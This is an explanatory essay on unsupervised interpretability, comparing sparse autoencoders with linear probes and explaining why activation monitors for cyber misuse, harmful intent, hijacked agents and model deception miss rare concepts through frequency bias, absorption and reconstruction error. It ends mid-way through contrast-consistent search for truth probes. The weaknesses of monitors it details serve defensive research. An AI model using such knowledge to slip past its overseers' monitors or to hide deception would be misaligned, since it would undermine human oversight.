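# Discovering unexpected features and detecting chosen concepts with unsupervised interpretability methods

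## What unsupervised methods offer and what a monitor needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In supervised methods, a person picks a property, collects examples with and without it, and trains a detector on them. Unsupervised methods split the network's internal activity into parts that nobody specified in advance, and people examine those parts afterwards. Researchers use them to find things in models and datasets that they hadn't thought to look for. Safety teams also want reliable alarms for particular dangers, such as a user seeking help with a cyberattack, and a method that is good at finding unexpected things may be poor at detecting them.

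### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands, for each token. This list is the token's activation at that layer. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and loosely call each position in the list a neuron.

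Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the neurons, rather than in single neurons. A concept here is any property of the text or of the model's processing that a person can state in words, such as "this is French" or "this user intends harm". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example from older systems that gave every word its own list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example from grammar. Suppose a model has just read the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ..." and we compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the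 last activation. If that sum is above some threshold when the subject is plural and below it when the subject is singular, the weights define a direction for grammatical number.

Researchers don't yet know how far this picture holds. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that single directions capture some concepts well, but that there is substantial evidence of others they do not capture. They consider the idea best treated as a useful approximation.

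A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. With 4,000 dimensions the limit is 4,000, but a language model appears to represent far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the points of a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition.

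Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap a little and the properties they represent interfere with each other. In Levine's worked example, the first two properties are both present at strength 1, and reading off the first one gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. That error is tolerable as long as few properties are present at once. Larger spaces can hold far more properties with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

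Superposition occurs in these toy networks but remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise without it. If the hypothesis is right, though, a model represents its concepts as a great many overlapping directions in its activations, and researchers have to work out those directions because the model does not come with a list of them.

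### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe finds one direction for one concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure as Google DeepMind uses it to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They start from a collection of prompts, each with a label: attack or harmless. They run every prompt through the language model and save the activations from a layer near the middle. The simplest probe is then a list of weights *w*, one for each number in an activation *x*, and its score for a prompt of *n* tokens is an average:

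score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

Training adjusts the weights so that prompts labeled "attack" score high and those labeled "harmless" score low. The operator then sets a threshold, and a prompt that scores above it triggers a countermeasure. The probe adds very little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. More elaborate probes now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

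An unsupervised decomposition starts from activations on a large body of ordinary text, without labels, and returns thousands or sometimes millions of features. Each feature, which many papers call a latent, gives every activation a number that is usually zero and is positive when whatever the feature responds to is present. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few features drawn from a large learned set.

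The features have no names. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and work out what they share, usually with a language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, gives examples. One feature from an SAE trained on news headlines matches protests and acts of dissent. Another, from general text, matches the Byzantine Empire and is active on passages in English, French and Spanish. A feature may not match any concept a person would recognise.

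When a probe for cyberattacks is trained, its weights change whenever it misclassifies an attack. An SAE's training instead penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features, equally across all text. Attacks make up a tiny share of that text, so the penalty hardly changes if no feature tracks them, or if one tracks them only half the time.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

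By early 2025, two large evaluations had found SAEs worse than simple baselines, while other researchers were reporting discoveries made with them. Peng and colleagues proposed reconciling these results by asking whether the concept is an input to the task or an output.

SAEs did badly on tasks where somebody specified the concept at the start, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player or making a model's answer mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and well on tasks where the goal was to find the concept. In one study, the goal was to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it. In another, it was to find what a model represents while it composes the second line of a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second line, which ends in that word.

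"Unknown" here means that the researcher doesn't know the answer to the question before the analysis, though the concept itself may be ordinary. For example, a researcher may understand surprise well but not know that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for the split. The weaker one is that an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so its features carry less information than the activations do and give a detector less to work with. This is true but doesn't settle much. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) proves that activations contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the complete input, since the model computes them from it. Probes on activations are still useful because a small classifier trained on limited data can extract the information more easily from activations than from the input. Features could in principle help a detector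 in the same way, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

The stronger reason is that discovery allows a later test to catch a feature's mistakes, while detection has no such step. Suppose a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers. The researcher can then set the SAE aside, have people or a language model mark every headline that mentions protest, and test the claim directly. This test works even if the feature was active on only a fifth of the protest headlines, and it can show that the claim is wrong. A detector built on the same feature would miss four out of five protest headlines.

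The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version of *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) makes a softer claim and shortens the title to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. Its abstract now argues that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery "even if" they may be less effective on known concepts. The paper also cites increasingly positive results on known concepts, particularly where cost and efficiency matter, and explicitly leaves that use open. The softer claim seems right. The paper sorts published results into two groups and gives plausible reasons for the pattern, but it doesn't test the same SAE on both kinds of task. A better SAE or a harder detection problem could also change the results for known concepts without affecting the argument about discovery.

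### What a monitor has to achieve

A monitor is a detector that runs on a model in use and raises an alarm when a chosen concept appears. Its concept is an input by definition. Four measures describe how well it does:

- Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.
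- AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random real case a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0.

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Precision depends on something else as well, namely how common real cases are. If *p* is the share of conversations that contain the target, then

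precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

If 100 out of a million conversations contain the target, a monitor with 95% recall catches 95 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. The table holds recall at 95% and varies only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
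|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Holding recall steady is a generous assumption, since a stricter threshold normally misses more real cases. The top row is realistic, as the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts and 1.23% of very long ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes one such target, conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, as "extremely rare", so rare that small differences in measurement noticeably change the reported numbers.

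AUROC doesn't reflect any of this, because it includes neither a threshold nor a base rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in records of the agents' tool calls. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, far more than in the example above, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

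Gao found a similar gap in monitors that use activations. Two monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 (for high-stakes requests) and 0.935 (for refusals the model was about to make). At thresholds fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, they caught 64% and 72% of cases. A third monitor, meant to predict when an agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted in its data, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases. That sample was just short of Gao's preset minimum of 40, so the result is better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does.

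False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same conversation repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after ten independent checks. The rates in the table are per conversation, so a monitor that scores every message needs a much lower rate per message. Verifying a very low rate also takes many test cases. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases that can certify a threshold as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the false positive rate allowed and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With δ at 5%, certifying a 5% rate takes 59 cases. Certifying a 0.01% rate takes about 30,000, and the cases have to resemble the traffic the monitor will process.

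Developers build these priorities into their monitors. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. They are more tolerant of occasional false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) say that high recall at a low false positive rate matters most, because a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. Their monitor, built at the company Reflection AI, detects 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless sessions. They used difficult harmless sessions to set the threshold, so the 5% is not an estimate of the false positive rate in everyday use.

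A reliable monitor keeps its recall high on the traffic it will actually face, at a false positive rate low enough for the rarity of its target. The acceptable rate depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm ends a conversation, 9,999 false alarms would wrongly cut off 9,999 users. If an alarm only sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate check, a 1% rate means that the second check has to process about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, which may be worthwhile. Recall matters in either case, because conversations the monitor misses never reach the second check.

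Errors matter far less in discovery than in monitoring. An investigator who reads 50 candidate SAE features and finds 45 meaningless has lost an afternoon but still has five leads. Precision of 10% is acceptable when a person only has to read 50 items once. Low recall also does less damage, since a few clear examples can be enough to suggest a concept, and the investigator can then search for the rest by other means. But a concept with no feature of its own may never appear on the investigator's list, so an empty list is only weak evidence that the model contains nothing concerning.

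## How a sparse autoencoder chooses its features, and why a wanted concept may be missing

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends on the math of the SAE's training. That math is short enough to write out in full, and it explains most of the ways a wanted concept can go missing.

### Encoder, sparsity step and decoder

An SAE's encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used the method on a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons and split its activations into as many as 131,072 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

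For every feature *i* the encoder holds a list of weights *w*ᵢ and an offset *b*ᵢ. Given an activation *x*, it computes

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ

Up to this point a feature works like a linear probe, except that its weights did not come from labelled examples. A sparsity step then removes most of the numbers. In the original design this is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the feature's value is *f*ᵢ = max(0, *z*ᵢ). The decoder holds one direction *d*ᵢ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results to a constant *c*:

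*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the average, over a large body of text, of the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes feature activity with weight λ, so that a typical activation is reconstructed from few active features. Each feature's value is multiplied by the length of its direction because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. On Claude 3 Sonnet, an average token had fewer than 300 active features out of the millions available.

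Two later designs change the sparsity step. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold θᵢ, keeps *z*ᵢ if it exceeds that threshold, and sets it to zero otherwise. Its penalty is λ times the number of active features, regardless of how large their values are.

An SAE's design affects which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK separates concepts by angle and can handle some that a flat boundary cannot. But it uses the same number of features for every token, which works poorly when some concepts occupy one direction and others need several. Days of the week, for example, form a circle in some models.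 In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their design's assumptions.

After training, a language model proposes names for the features, a step called automatic interpretation. In the version that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used at Google DeepMind in 2025, the language model reads some texts on which a feature is strongly active, some on which it is less active and some on which it is inactive, then describes what the feature seems to respond to. The model then estimates the feature's values on further texts without being told the real values. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the real values.

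An average of these scores can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly every feature responds to one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features do the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

The automatic description of an individual feature can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have concluded that the SAE had no such feature.

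### What the loss rewards

Suppose that a concept is present in a fraction *p* of tokens. When present, it adds *a* times a direction of length 1 to the activation, and this direction is at right angles to all the others. If no feature covers the concept, the reconstruction is off by *a*, and the squared error is *a*² on each of those tokens. If a dedicated feature with value *f* covers it, the loss on those tokens is

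(*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*

This is smallest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, as long as *a* is larger than λ/2, and the loss is then λ*a* − λ²/4. The saving on each token is *a*² − λ*a* + λ²/4, which is (*a* − λ/2)². Only a fraction *p* of tokens contain the concept, so a dedicated feature lowers the average loss by

*p*(*a* − λ/2)²

The amount by which a feature reduces the loss grows roughly with the square of the concept's strength, but only in proportion to its frequency. However, frequencies can differ by factors of thousands or millions, and strengths are unlikely to differ that much. For example, suppose λ = 0.2, a matter of style is present in 2% of tokens at strength 1, and a kind of deception is twice as strong but present in only one token in 100,000. The feature for style then reduces the loss about 450 times as much as the feature for deception.

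| Training set-up | Saving from a style feature | Saving from a deception feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.0162 | 0.0000361 | about 450 |
| TopK | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 500 |
| JumpReLU | 0.016 | 0.000038 | about 420 |
| L1 penalty, deception sampled 100 times as often | 0.0162 | 0.00361 | about 4.5 |

The TopK row uses a saving of *pa*², which assumes that one of the *k* places is free, and the JumpReLU row uses *p*(*a*² − λ). The ratio hardly changes with the design, but it drops to about 4.5 if the training data contain the rare concept 100 times as often.

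This simplified calculation assumes that the concept always has the same strength, that no existing feature already covers part of it, and that training finds the best solution. It also assumes that directions do not overlap, which is false if superposition occurs. The values of λ and *a* are only illustrations. If an SAE had unlimited features, adding one for any concept stronger than λ/2 would lower the loss, however rare the concept. The ratio matters because the number of features is limited and concepts compete for them.

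Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether an SAE has a feature for it. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data, and looked for a matching feature. They found features for almost all of the frequently mentioned chemical elements, but not for the rarely mentioned ones. In each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features (those active at least once in a large sample). An SAE would therefore need around a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

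By the same rule, an SAE would need roughly 100,000 features to include the deception concept in the example. An SAE with 16,000 features, a common size in research, would be too small, but the largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about 12 million live features, would be large enough. However, the rule is based on concepts named by a single word, and nobody has shown that it holds for something as diffuse as deception.

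An SAE can also lack a feature for a concept that the model handles well. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Information about the others may still be present in combinations of features. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A classifier that takes many features as input can use such a combination, but a person looking for a single feature for the concept will not find one.

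The same thing happens with images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a feature that matches birds with purple underparts, which appear in very few photographs in the dataset. None of the four images retrieved for the closest feature showed purple underparts.

### Changing the training text

If frequency matters this much, one remedy is to train the SAE on text that contains more of the wanted concept. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), as part of work on detecting prompts about biological weapons. They added extra synthetic text about biology to the SAEs' training mixture. Classifiers that used the resulting features did better on every test set except one, labeled "human". The test sets with better results were synthetic, like the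 added text, so the gain may depend on how closely the added text resembles the text the detector will run on. They presented the work as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs lacked features specific to conversation. They had trained the SAEs on a chat model's activations for web-style text formatted as user prompts, rather than for the model's own conversations. They retrained some SAEs from scratch on conversations and briefly fine-tuned others. Both methods closed about half the gap between the SAEs and linear probes in detecting harmful intent.

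Half the gap remained, though. Smith and colleagues tried adding the prompts they had used to train their harmful-intent probes, sometimes repeated several times. They also reset a share of the features to random starting values, in case all the existing ones were "already taken". Neither change had an effect distinguishable from noise. According to the calculation, more examples of a concept should make a feature for it more worthwhile, so this result is some evidence that rarity wasn't the only obstacle. Harmful intent may not be the kind of single direction assumed in the calculation.

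*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) extends the approach by proposing specialised SAEs for a chosen subject area, to represent its frequent and rare concepts more evenly. The developer has to choose the subject in advance, which makes the method somewhat less useful for discovering unexpected features. It also needs relevant text, though not labels on each example.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

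An SAE discards part of every activation. The three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet each left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of this loss comes from the L1 penalty. In the calculation above, the penalty lowered the best value for a feature from *a* to *a* − λ/2, so even when a feature's direction matches its concept exactly, its value is too low. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this particular bias.

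The missing part matters to a monitor if it contains information about the monitor's target. Smith and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for harmful intent on the reconstructions and comparing them with probes on the original activations. The two did almost equally well on prompts similar to the training data. On prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the probes on reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the reconstructions had lost some information about harmful intent.

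Board games allow a stricter test, because the rules of the game supply a list of concepts that a model should represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained to predict chess moves. On a measure of how well single features identified properties of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 and linear probes scored 0.98. Using several features to rebuild the whole board raised the SAEs' score to 0.85, still below the probes' 0.98. The activations therefore contained information about the board that the SAEs had not recovered.

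Sometimes the problem is in the model rather than the SAE. On 6 of 15 concepts from chess strategy, linear probes also scored below the researchers' threshold for success, and the SAEs did worst on the same six. A linear probe is therefore a useful check when a feature seems to be missing. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept clearly at that layer.

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in models from Google and Meta, using about 247,000 activations. A linear formula predicted a large part of this error from the original activation, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. They summarize the predictable part as about half, with results for individual SAEs between 15% and 72%. Shi and colleagues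 caution that these percentages are averages over the activation's dimensions and do not translate directly into a share of the total error. Even so, the results mean that SAEs systematically leave out some regions of the activation space.

A larger SAE has less error than a smaller one, but mostly reconstructs the same tokens poorly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained as the number of features grew. The curve levels off at about 19%. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they measured, and a different method might do better, but it suggests that increasing the SAE's size alone will not eliminate the error.

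### Splitting and absorption

Another drawback of larger SAEs is that they often divide a broad concept among several narrow features, which is known as feature splitting. Of the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

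Splitting may sometimes reflect finer detail about the model, but it can also come from the loss alone. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two clusters, in which a randomly constructed set of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best possible set of two. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the same researchers found one yes-or-no property spread over at least ten features, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious theme.

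Splitting complicates monitoring but is manageable if somebody finds all the pieces. Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered it while looking for features that track the first letter of a word. One SAE had a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It was active on almost all of them, but not on "short", where a second feature, for the word "short" in its various spellings, was active instead.

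This happens because it lowers the SAE's loss. Suppose one unit-length direction represents "starts with S", another at right angles to it represents "short", and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept has to activate both, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the decoder direction of the "short" feature is instead the sum of the two directions, that feature alone reconstructs the word perfectly, and the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. The sum has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ.

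Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small simulation with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one concept appeared only alongside a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept did not activate whenever the specific one was present. The four concepts' directions were at right angles, so absorption doesn't require superposition.

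They also checked that the language model relied on the absorbed information. The "short" feature's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but the feature was about five times as active as the general one would normally be, which made up the difference. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After they removed the small "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect on that preference.

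Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. The average rate reached about 35% of the words that a linear probe classified correctly. Chanin and colleagues consider their measure an underestimate because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes its place. Shi and colleagues note that the measure depends on thresholds set by hand and has no estimate of false positives. The tests on language models covered only first letters, so the 35% figure is weak evidence of how often absorption would affect a concept such as deception.

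But the mechanism could affect any concept that has common special cases. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for requests to cause harm and a specific one for phishing emails. With absorption, the general feature would not activate on phishing emails. A researcher who read the texts that most strongly activated the general feature would find nothing wrong, because they would all be real requests to cause harm.

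Adjusting the sparsity reduces one kind of error but increases another. In the first-letter tests, features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. Very small SAEs merge concepts that often occur together into one feature, a separate problem that Shi and colleagues call hedging.

### Features narrower than their names

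Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, in which a feature fails to activate on texts that fit its description. Automatic interpretation is poorly suited to detecting this because it bases the description mainly on texts that activated the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that most earlier tests checked whether a feature responded to new text matching its description, and proposes a test that needs no description.

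Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear example while comparing detectors on 113 datasets. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature, which automatic interpretation had described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64.

They first suspected that the detector as a whole relied on irrelevant features that happened to work in English, but removing those features raised its AUROC on the French sentences by only 0.024. They then translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and not active at all on the French one. The feature was for the English phrase, although its name suggested it was for a kind of room.

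Other features are broader. Templeton and colleagues found many that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they had trained their SAEs only on text. You can't tell from a feature's name whether it is narrow or broad, so anyone who wants to use it as a detector has to test it on translations, paraphrases and any other inputs the monitor is likely to receive.

### Different features from the same model

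If SAEs recovered a fixed list of concepts from a model, a larger SAE should find the same concepts as a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed things. Shi and colleagues put the total reduction in error at about 10%.

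But many features of the larger SAE were combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It accounted for 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions, using about four active parts for each. In an example from related work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Like absorption, combining features this way can lower the penalty, because one active feature adds less to it than three. Leask and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct SAE size and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

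The features an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of training, as Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). The size of the difference depends on the settings. Leask and colleagues trained two small SAEs from different starting points and found that 94% of the features in the first had a close counterpart in the second. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across runs when 64 features were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were.

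*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each feature the chance that an independent training run would produce a similar one. Stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording. As a group, though, they occupied much the same region of the activation space from run to run, and each SAE divided that region into features differently.

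Relying on one training run is therefore risky when looking for a rare concept, because features that are seldom active are the least likely to reappear in another run. One response is to train several SAEs and pool their features, which gave Gerasimov and colleagues SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance. A single run can sometimes be enough to identify fragile features. In *Neighbor Crowding*, six statistics from one run predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which features would be stable.

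### Clusters or true units

These results are relevant to a dispute about what features are. The more ambitious view is that a model computes with a definite set of concepts, which a good enough SAE would list. In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues took no side, but they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models". By 2025, Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from finding a model's true concepts, and doubted whether such concepts exist. They wondered whether "other feature clustering or dictionary learning methods" could give similar results with fewer resources.

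In the simplest case, a TopK SAE with *k* = 1, the SAE is a clustering method. It assigns each activation to one direction and records how far the activation extends along it, so activations are grouped by angle. With a larger *k*, each activation can belong to several groups at once. A clustering can be useful without being the only correct one. For example, a shop might sort its customers into 5 groups or 50, depending on how much detail it needs.

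Theory does not guarantee that a trained SAE will recover a unique set of features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the known proofs of unique recovery require conditions, such as no two directions being too similar, and that little is known about whether trained SAEs meet them. The simple encoder may also be too weak to find the right feature values, even when the directions are correct.

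An SAE can score well and have features with convincing names even when training has barely changed its directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Shi et al., 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some of their weights at or near their random starting values. In its tests, the restricted versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretation, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept with a single feature.

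Other evidence, however, shows that features do reflect something the model has learned. When Templeton and colleagues artificially raised the values of selected features, Claude 3 Sonnet's output changed in ways that fitted the features' descriptions. In a test of how well a few features could control one specific behaviour of GPT-2 small, trained SAEs clearly beat a version with random decoder directions. In the chess experiments, SAEs scored far lower on a model with random weights than on the trained one.

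None of this requires a unique list of concepts, however, and such a list is hard to reconcile with the differences between SAEs of different sizes and training runs. For current SAEs, the clustering view fits the evidence better. On that view, a missing feature need not mean that the SAE failed. The boundary of "harmful intent" comes from a policy that people wrote, and there is no particular reason to expect the groups that best compress ordinary text to match it. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that the model in their own study does not treat harmful intent as a basic concept and that the SAE was working as intended. They also consider it possible that the model has the concept and the SAE failed to learn it, and they could not tell from their experiments which explanation was right.

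### What newer designs repair

Several newer designs aim to reduce splitting and absorption. The best known, the Matryoshka SAE, arranges its features in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it. A small inner group has too few features to devote one to "short", so its general feature for words beginning with S has to cover "short" as well. A larger group can then include a specific feature for "short" without leaving a gap in what the general feature covers.

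This works, at least on the available tests. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a comparison of more than 200 SAEs, absorption worsened in every design except Matryoshka as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. At the largest size, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight measures. A later audit advised against using two of these measures, partly because one had ranked a set of correct features below many trained SAEs. The audit didn't test the absorption measure, but Matryoshka SAEs also led on a measure that passed.

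Matryoshka SAEs have drawbacks. At a given sparsity, they ranked only in the middle for reconstruction accuracy. In one comparison on a small model in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), they were also less consistent between training runs, scoring 0.67 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.78 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU. The nesting imposes a hierarchy on the features, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, finding general and specific features in such an SAE does not show that the model organises its concepts that way.

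Other proposals have the same aim. *C²R* (2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises an SAE for spreading one concept over several features, and *Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy directly into the features. Features that score better on these measures have not yet clearly improved detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka, and found a slight upward trend in detection performance that was not statistically significant.

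These designs also do little to solve the problem of rare concepts. Their training still averages the reconstruction error over all tokens, so the amount by which a feature reduces that error remains proportional to how often its concept occurs. Nesting may even favour common concepts more, because a feature in the innermost group improves every reconstruction, while one that appears only in the outermost group improves just the last. A developer who wants a feature for a rare kind of deception still has to find more text that contains that kind of deception.

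## Searching for one chosen concept without labels

Sparse autoencoder training weights all text equally, so a rare concept has little influence on the result. Developers can instead aim unsupervised training at one concept if they know a property of it that can stand in for labels. Researchers have tried this mostly with truth. A truth probe could expose a model that gives answers it represents as false. Such a probe would be most useful on questions that people can't answer themselves and therefore can't label.

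### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and that one of them must be. They expected few other things in a language model to have this property. The method has five steps:

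1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Nobody records which answer is right.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones. Without this step, the clearest difference between the two groups would be the final word.
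4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the one for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all pairs of (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².
5. To answer a question, average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Above 0.5, the answer is "Yes".

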